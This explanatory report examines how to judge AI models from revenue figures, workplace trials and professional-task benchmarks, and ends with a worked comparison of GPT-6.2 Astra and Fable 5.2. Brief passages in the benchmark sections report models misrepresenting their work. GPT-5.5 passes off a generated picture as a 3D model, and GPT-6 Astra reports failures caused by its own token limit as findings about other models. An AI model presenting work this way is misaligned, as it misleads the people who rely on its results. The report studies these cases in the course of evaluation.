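Advertising revenue is also weak evidence about a model, whatever the period, because it comes from advertisers seeking customers for their own products. The person who asked the question hasn't paid and may not think much of the answer. High advertising revenue shows that many people use ChatGPT and that companies want to reach them, but the same is true of plenty of free websites. The revenue may not even show that the ads work, since some early buyers may have been experimenting. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August announcement came several days after advertising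 agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results.

A reader comparing two developers should exclude advertising revenue. Anthropic earns its revenue from metered use and subscriptions, not advertising.

### Gross and net booking

Many companies buy a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $15. Under gross booking, the developer records $100 of revenue and $15 of expense, while under net booking it records $85 of revenue. The developer ends up with $85 either way, but its reported revenue is 18% higher under gross booking.

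Anthropic books these sales gross, while OpenAI books some of its sales through partners net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or only an agent of the cloud provider. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

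When Axios compared the companies, Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion and OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated that booking revenue on a net basis would cut its figure by 6% to 10%. That would leave Anthropic with $58.5 billion to $61 billion, still about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead, so the accounting difference explains at most about a quarter of the gap.

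The estimate that booking revenue net of the cloud providers' share would cut Anthropic's total by 6% to 10% is plausible. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cut of 6% to 10% would therefore mean that these providers keep roughly 12% to 20% of what they sell. A much larger cut would require them to keep an implausibly large share.

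Booking methods can also distort revenue growth. If a customer who used to buy directly from a developer starts buying the same amount through a cloud provider, the developer's reported revenue stays the same with gross booking but drops with net booking, even though the customer's opinion of the model hasn't changed.

### Who is paying, and whether they could stop

Five customers provided about $8.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about a quarter of the total. They spent an average of $1.7 billion each. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue, according to Reuters' reading of a draft prospectus (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). When revenue is this concentrated, one company's decision can sharply raise or lower it. But a very large customer may be a software firm that builds the model into its own product, in which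 case its spending also reflects the choices of everyone who uses that product.

The rest of the revenue comes from many customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 of them had spent more than $10 million. Curiosity or a good video can't easily explain so many large purchases.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this by dividing what their customers from a year ago spend now by what those customers spent then. At 900%, the group spends nine times as much, even counting anyone who left. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from customers who had already tried the product.

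The net revenue retention figure is some of the strongest evidence in the S-1, but a few large customers could account for it. Suppose ten customers each spend $1 million in the first year. In the second year, nine leave and the tenth spends $90 million. Net revenue retention is then 900%. A reader would also want to know the share of customers who stayed, which in this example is 10%.

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. For an investor this is a risk, but it makes the revenue better evidence of quality, because customers can act on their opinion of the model every month. (They still face the work of switching.)

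That evidence may get weaker, because Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts they can't cancel, which offer lower prices in return for a minimum spend. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computers and resell its models. Each also holds a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which cites CNBC. PitchBook (2026) describes them as both its largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale.

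When an AI developer does business with its own investors, which critics often call circular, the deal raises the developer's revenue only if an investor buys the developer's models. If Nvidia invests in a developer and the developer buys Nvidia's chips, only Nvidia's revenue rises. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and then spends $2 billion a year on its models for its own staff. An outsider can't tell whether the cloud company bought the models because they were good or because it wanted its investment to do well. If the cloud company instead resells $2 billion of access to hospitals and banks, those customers chose the models themselves. Much of Anthropic's revenue through Amazon and Google probably comes from resale of this kind, so the two companies' large share of its revenue is less worrying than it looks.

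A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more useful to the furniture firm than any total. The managers could ask each developer how many retailers have used its model for customer letters for more than a year, and whether those retailers now spend more or less than at first.

### Sales below cost

A company can have high revenue because it sells its product for less than it costs to provide. Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025 and took in less than $4.6 billion, but that loss doesn't show that it sold below cost, because most of the computing that AI developers pay for isn't used to answer customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid, on average, far more than it cost to run the models for them. Revenue was $16.3 billion, and computing to serve customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion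 on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

It is less clear whether revenues also cover the research. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charge was non-cash and unrelated to customers, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

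A developer can make money on average while selling to some customers below cost. Suppose it has two customers. A subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $60 of computing, and a bank pays $500 and uses $50. Together they bring in $520 for $110 of computing, but the developer loses $40 a month on the subscriber. The subscriber's $20 isn't evidence that they would pay $60, and they might leave if charged that much. MiniMax lost more than half of its model's use on OpenRouter when the model stopped being free.

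Fixed costs could make low prices more common. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it owes much of that even if customers use little. A company that has already paid for its computers earns more by selling spare capacity cheaply than by leaving it idle. If demand is weaker than expected, falling prices could keep Anthropic's sales volume up for a while.

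### Revenue as a measure of AI progress

Some forecasters use revenue to judge the progress of AI as a whole. One simple method is to extrapolate the growth of AI revenue to find when that revenue would make up most of the world economy, and to use that date as a rough estimate of when AI will be able to do most human work. At the end of 2025, this method gave a date in the early 2030s.

Forecasters who favour the method argue that revenue is much harder to game than a benchmark, and that it has a clear endpoint because economists know roughly how large the world economy is. They have a point about gaming, since contamination once raised an early Gemini model's score on a programming test by about 15 points, while a different booking method would change Anthropic's revenue by 10% at most. But the advertising figures show that a run rate is easier to inflate than recognised revenue.

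Other forecasters give revenue much less weight. They ask which company's revenue to extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. Adding the companies' revenues together doesn't solve the problem. If the furniture firm pays a software company, which pays a model developer, which pays a cloud provider, which buys chips from Nvidia, four companies count some of the same money as revenue.

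They also object to assuming that growth continues at the same percentage, because young companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger. The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells about $68 billion a year, while the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion, or about 1,800 times as much. If revenue kept growing twelvefold a year, as it did in the year to September 2026, it would match that output in about three years. At 47% a quarter it would take nearly five years, and at a doubling every year almost eleven. Past start-ups don't help in choosing between these rates, because none has grown to the size of the world economy. To choose, a forecaster has to estimate what future models will be able to do, but the revenue figures were supposed to provide that estimate.

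Supporters of the method reply that growth that doesn't slow is informative. They argue that most companies find one successful product and then improve it gradually, so a developer that still more than doubles its sales every year at around $100 billion must be repeatedly releasing new and more useful products. Anthropic was well above that growth rate in the third quarter, with about two-thirds of those sales. It grew 47% in the quarter, a pace that would multiply its sales by 4.7 over a year. In its S-1, the company says it expects its growth rate to decline.

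Revenue can show whether better test scores are turning into work that people will pay for. Anthropic's revenue record is strong evidence that they are, but it is a poor basis for predicting the year of a future development.

### One total for many models

The furniture firm is choosing one model, but a developer's revenue covers all its models. Suppose a developer's sales rise from $10 billion to $12 billion. Sales of its cheap model may have risen from $4 billion to $8 billion while sales of its best model fell from $6 billion to $4 billion. The developer would report 20% growth even though customers were leaving the model the firm's managers had in mind.

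Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown shows how hard it is to infer causes from total revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a rough patch in quality compared with rivals. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, that customers worried about how long Anthropic kept their data when they used Claude Fable, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. The price cuts are another explanation, and a shortage of computing may be one too, because Anthropic would have had little reason to rent $5 billion of capacity at high prices if it already had plenty. All of these could be true, and total revenue can't separate them. Usage figures for each model before and after each launch would be better evidence.

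Revenue also leaves out harm to third parties. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing scam letters pays the same price per token as the furniture firm, and the victims' losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine months' sales. Breaking a policy doesn't always hurt anyone, and the estimate covers only customers Anthropic caught.

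Finally, revenue can't reflect abilities that a developer hasn't yet put on sale. The 722 mathematics manuscripts were the most striking evidence that autumn of what OpenAI's systems could do, but customers couldn't buy the model that produced them, so it added nothing directly to OpenAI's sales.

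## Measuring what happens when models do real work

A company can pay for a model and use it every day without getting more done. The furniture firm's clerks may like the drafts because editing is less tiring than writing, even if each letter takes as long as before. The invoices and login records wouldn't show this. To find out whether the work has improved, the managers need a deployment study, which measures results in real work.

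### What a deployment study has to add

A study of a model's effect on work needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the model. Suppose a firm gives its complaints clerks a model in January, and by March their replies take 20% less time. The clerks may be faster only because the complaints they handled around Christmas were harder. Comparing clerks who volunteered to use the model with those who didn't can also mislead, because the volunteers may have been faster to begin with. Randomly choosing which complaints are answered with the model solves both problems. Epoch AI said its estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers fell short of causal evidence because it had no comparison group of engineers working without AI.

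The managers should also choose the outcome before they start. If they check ten unrelated measures and the model affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change. They must also pick an outcome that the model can't raise without improving the work. "Letters sent per clerk" is a bad choice because a wrong letter makes the customer write again, and the clerk's second reply adds to the count.

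Finally, the study has to count every cost, including checking and repair. Suppose 80% of the drafts are good. A clerk spends two minutes checking each one, catches half of the bad drafts and rewrites them in ten minutes. The other half go out, and each costs the firm an hour of phone calls and corrected refunds. The average complaint then takes

$$2 + 0.1\times 10 + 0.1\times 60 = 9$$

minutes, compared with ten when clerks write everything themselves (assuming their own letters never need repair). If the managers stopped the clock when the letter went out, they would record three minutes and think the model had saved seven.

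### Experienced developers who worked more slowly with AI

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial that largely met these requirements. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to do work they had already planned. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. Each one listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

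The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes that other programmers asked for in review, so it covered much of the time spent fixing the code.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
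|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Expert developers who had used AI tools for weeks on their own projects were wrong about whether the tools were helping them. After spending 100 minutes on a task with AI, a developer would typically have believed that AI had saved 25 minutes. Based on the measured average, the same task would have taken about 84 minutes without it.

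Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers (4% of their time), and review and clean up the AI's output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were also hard for a model to help with, because they averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten rules that the developers knew but that weren't available to the model. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well.

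In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so measuring output in lines would have made the trial look like a success for AI. They report that earlier field studies of programmers found gains of 14% to 51%, but those studies counted lines, saved changes or submissions, all of which can rise without anyone getting more done.

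The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is much stronger evidence that these developers didn't speed up than that they slowed by exactly 19%. Developers reported their own hours, although the recordings provided a check. By chance, the tasks randomly assigned to AI were also slightly harder, and adjusting for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty reduced the difference from 34% to 19%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

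### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

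METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

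Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. Over all ten, AI cuts the total time by 27%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%, even if they randomly assign the remaining tasks correctly.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, fits this explanation. It estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, but 12% on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks they held back were even more promising, the true average saving would be higher. The trial can't show how much higher, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025.

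Agents also made timekeeping harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long either task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. The furniture firm can avoid much of this trouble by running its own trial early, before the clerks depend on the drafts.

### Faster work and more valuable work

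Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate an employer's gain, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still splits the day evenly, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes.

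The work done in a day before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work done in a day with AI would have taken twelve hours without it, a gain of 50%. The increase in value normally falls between the two, because the extra code changes weren't worth the time they took before AI. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by 41%.

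The gap between the three gains widens as AI gets faster. If a code change that took five hours now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a clerk who now writes every customer a two-page letter instead of two paragraphs may work three times as fast but add almost no value.

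METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median answers to the three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Even these lower estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The lowest estimates came from METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey probably over-represents people with strong views.

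### Customer-support workers who gained

The best-known field study with a positive result concerns work much closer to the furniture firm's. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company. An assistant built on a version of GPT-3 read each customer's chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant to different workers at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had just received it with those still waiting.

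Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that the assistant's suggestions, learned from the best workers' chats, spread those workers' methods to newcomers.

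Differences in the people and the tasks better explain why support workers gained while METR's developers lost time. The quality of the model can't explain it, because the developers had a much stronger one. A support worker in their second month may not know a fix that colleagues have typed out hundreds of times, while a developer with five years on a project often knows more about it than the model does. A suggested reply also takes seconds to read, but a change to a million-line codebase may take longer to check than to write.

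METR assigned tasks at random, while the support company chose who got the assistant first, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had to assume that the two groups' results would otherwise have changed similarly over time. Problems resolved per hour is also a weaker measure than time spent on tasks listed beforehand, because a worker could raise it by closing chats too soon. However, the economists checked customer satisfaction and found no sign of a general fall in quality.

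The study is a reason for the furniture firm to record each clerk's experience and report results for new and senior clerks separately. It is also a reason to be wary of simple calculations. Resolving 15% more problems per hour saves about 1.3 minutes on a ten-minute job, much less than the seven minutes the firm calculated for a model with a 90% success rate. Today's models write better drafts than that assistant did, but clerks still have to read the complaint, look things up and deal with the customer.

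### Tests built from paid work

Deployment studies are slow, and by the time METR published its first trial, developers were already moving to newer models. Several organisations have tried to get some of the same realism from benchmarks by using tasks that people do for a living. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, compared three of them in February:

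| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Origin | Past freelance work | Written by experts for the test | Written by experts for the test |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
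| Marking | People compare the result with a professional's | People compare the result with a professional's | A model checks the result against a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The best scores ranged from 4% to 74% in the same month, so whether AI could "do paid work" depended heavily on which work the tester chose. The time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to how hard it was for a model, since scores were much lower on the two-hour tasks than on the seven-hour ones.

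The **Remote Labor Index** tests AI agents on professional projects such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it. Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%.

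Many failures were basic. About 18% of the results had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The markers agreed with one another 94% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce, since two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the last figure as 16.1% in July. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about 5 percentage points either way, so the improvement is large even at the low end.

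Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. Better models probably account for most of the rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 also had extra time and software and scored only about 4%.

Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. At its success rate of 15.8%, a client who used it for every project would spend up to about $950 per acceptable result, before paying anyone to check the work. The average project originally cost about $600. Clients who knew which kinds of project the model does well could spend much less.

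The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model could replace the human markers. The automated marker, calibrated on older models, gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 18.8%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but missed faults that a client would find. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was in fact crude and untextured, but a marker would notice this only by opening the 3D file.

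The benchmark covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. It leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client, and work that graders can't easily judge in a web browser, such as the back end of a website.

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy and had experts write 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. Other experts see the model's work beside a professional's and say which they prefer. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. Losing a comparison over slightly clumsy formatting lowers the score as much as losing one over a quote with the wrong price.

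The tasks come with nearly everything needed to do them, or leave it for the model to find on the web, whereas a real account manager might first have to find out which of three price lists is current. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed, so a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can look up what happened.

The company Mercor tried to make the tasks in its APEX-Agents test messier by having models find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder, so the score may be lower than it would be on a random sample of the same professionals' work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test's awkward set of 79 tools also held the models back. About nine in ten tasks require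 a written answer rather than a finished document, and none involves a meeting or a phone call.

Stronger models have come out since February 2026, so current scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents are probably higher. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they don't think a perfect score would mean that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. Each task is a single request with a single result, while real clients change their minds and leave things out. If scores are high, they expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time assigning them and checking the results.

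Experience with GDPval so far supports that caution. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that models matched the human experts soon after the benchmark's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI has since tested models on less tidy tasks from its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October.

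### What companies report about their own results

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped rising. AI could still be useful at the other 63%, because other changes in profit can hide its effect. Suppose the furniture firm's model saves 233 hours a month and an hour of a clerk's time costs $30. After the $1,000 monthly subscription, the firm gains about $72,000 a year. If its operating profit is usually around $4 million and moves by $400,000 a year with the price of timber, no one could find the gain in the accounts.

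A model can help without producing a gain in the firm's accounts. If the clerks use the free hours to answer the phone sooner, customers benefit but the wage bill stays the same. If every furniture firm adopts the same model, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. The 37% may instead overstate the gain, because it comes from executives estimating the effect of spending they had approved, and METR's developers were wrong even about work they had done themselves.

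Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a working paper based on another survey, in which 78% of firms said they used AI. Their executives estimated that AI had added a modest 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Orrell also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that the seven biggest technology companies had become more profitable per dollar of sales, while the rest of the S&P 500 share index had not. This comparison can't isolate AI's effect, because the seven differ from the rest in many other ways and several of them sell AI.

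The widely reported 2025 claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, questionnaires from 153 business leaders at conferences, and a review of public AI projects. None of these was a random sample of companies or pilots.

The 95% headline also used the wrong denominator. The report said that 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into use with a measurable effect. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report said that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four in five of those that ran one. The report also defined success strictly for specialised tools, so a pilot that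 helped staff could count as a failure if it had no measured effect on profit.

Outside reviewers can make a company's evidence more credible, but the company may still control what readers see. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

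The experience of Klarna, a payments company, shows how a published success can change with time. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from eleven.

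Those figures had no proper comparison group. If the assistant mostly took the easier questions, its two minutes should be compared with the time people used to spend on easy questions. Suppose the easy questions had taken people five minutes each and the hardest third had taken 23. The old average would be eleven minutes, but the assistant would have cut the time for easy questions from five minutes to two. One month was also too short to show whether customers with difficult problems would tolerate the new service.

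In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept its AI assistant, which it said late that year was doing the work of 853 agents, although many commentators had treated the change as proof that chatbots can't do customer service.

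## A worked judgement: GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday tasks. Astra's main rival was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released earlier that month. By early December people could judge Astra by examples, complaints, test scores, usage figures and revenue reports, but these supported different conclusions.

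Suppose a judge starts by giving Astra a 50% chance of doing better work than Fable 5.2 on long professional tasks. After each piece of evidence, the judge revises that figure with a likelihood ratio, as the furniture firm's managers did with the launch video. The ratios are rough judgements, and another careful reader could choose different ones.

### Launch examples and early testers

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the pair "a new standard for professional work" and advertises improvements such as better-designed websites, more polished presentations and richer 3D designs. OpenAI could have found good examples of each whether Astra was better or worse than Fable, so the judge stays at 50%.

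One showcase gave the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. According to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed, of which 35 attached to their targets. A biologist can use that 11% success rate, but would also want to know how many designs OpenAI dropped before the laboratory stage and how often other tools succeed on the same targets.

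The first reactions from people with early access were mostly hostile. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, found both models almost unusable on very complex tasks, and that the developer Theo Browne published a letter to OpenAI about why he hated Astra. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists recurring complaints that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on jobs too early and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. But testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that Browne preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding but praised Astra's ability to operate a computer as "nuts".

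These complaints are a selected sample too, since angry reviews spread further than lukewarm ones. They still deserve some weight because several people reported the same faults and OpenAI, which has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, partly agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on launch day that the company had a lot of work left to make its models easier to use and work with.

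OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. If so, some of the complaints are about a version that customers never received. A buyer can check whether they apply to the released model by giving it similar jobs.

If complaints like these are 1.4 times as likely when Astra is the worse model, the judge's figure falls from 50% to 42%.

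### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, put Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top. This makes a large difference in general ability less likely. Small differences on the index mean little, because a model's score can shift by a few points. Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by late October, while Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166, presumably because Epoch had added more test results.

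The overall score also doesn't show programmers how well a model codes. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics benchmarks but scored three points below Fable 5.1 on software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same weakness. Huxiu reports that it scored level with its predecessor and below Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents.

Astra came first on GDPx, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, which came second. The gap is about six tasks. If each task counts as a pass or a fail and the two models' results overlap about as much as they did in the furniture firm's test, the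 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points.

Safety filters complicate the GDPx ranking because they stop both models from attempting some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. A laboratory should count those refusals as failures, since the work would not get done, but a bank can ignore them.

Kan and colleagues agree with the testers that Astra is very unpleasant to work with, and they rate it poorly at software engineering. They argue that most people posting about it aren't giving it hard enough problems, so their opinions reflect how unpleasant it is more than how capable it is. That may be right, but the unpleasantness also adds to the cost of using the model, because if an engineer needs twenty minutes to understand a summary, the employer pays for that time.

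OpenAI's own figures are more favourable to Astra. It said that Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats OpenAI's note that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model had taken over. The two scores therefore don't cover quite the same tasks.

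Astra and Fable have the same list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Mowshowitz (2026) gives for Fable in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The claimed twentyfold difference in cost must come mainly from how many tokens each model used and how much of its input it could reuse at a discount. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable produced almost four times the median model's output and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. Astra is probably much cheaper on hard jobs, but a buyer with easier tasks shouldn't expect a twentyfold saving.

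Together, the benchmarks slightly favour Astra on quality. The judge weighs them as evidence at 1.4 to 1 in Astra's favour, which cancels out the testers' complaints and brings their estimate back to 50%.

### Epoch's own work, marked by hand

In November Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, and that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

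The first round of this test, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

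Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of those requirements, and Epoch could hand the task over only if the score were 100%. The unmet requirements can be the important ones. Hong and colleagues write that in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

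GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had both scored 65% in October. If Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same, Anthropic's new model improved by 17 points while OpenAI's didn't improve. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which can only have lowered Anthropic's average.

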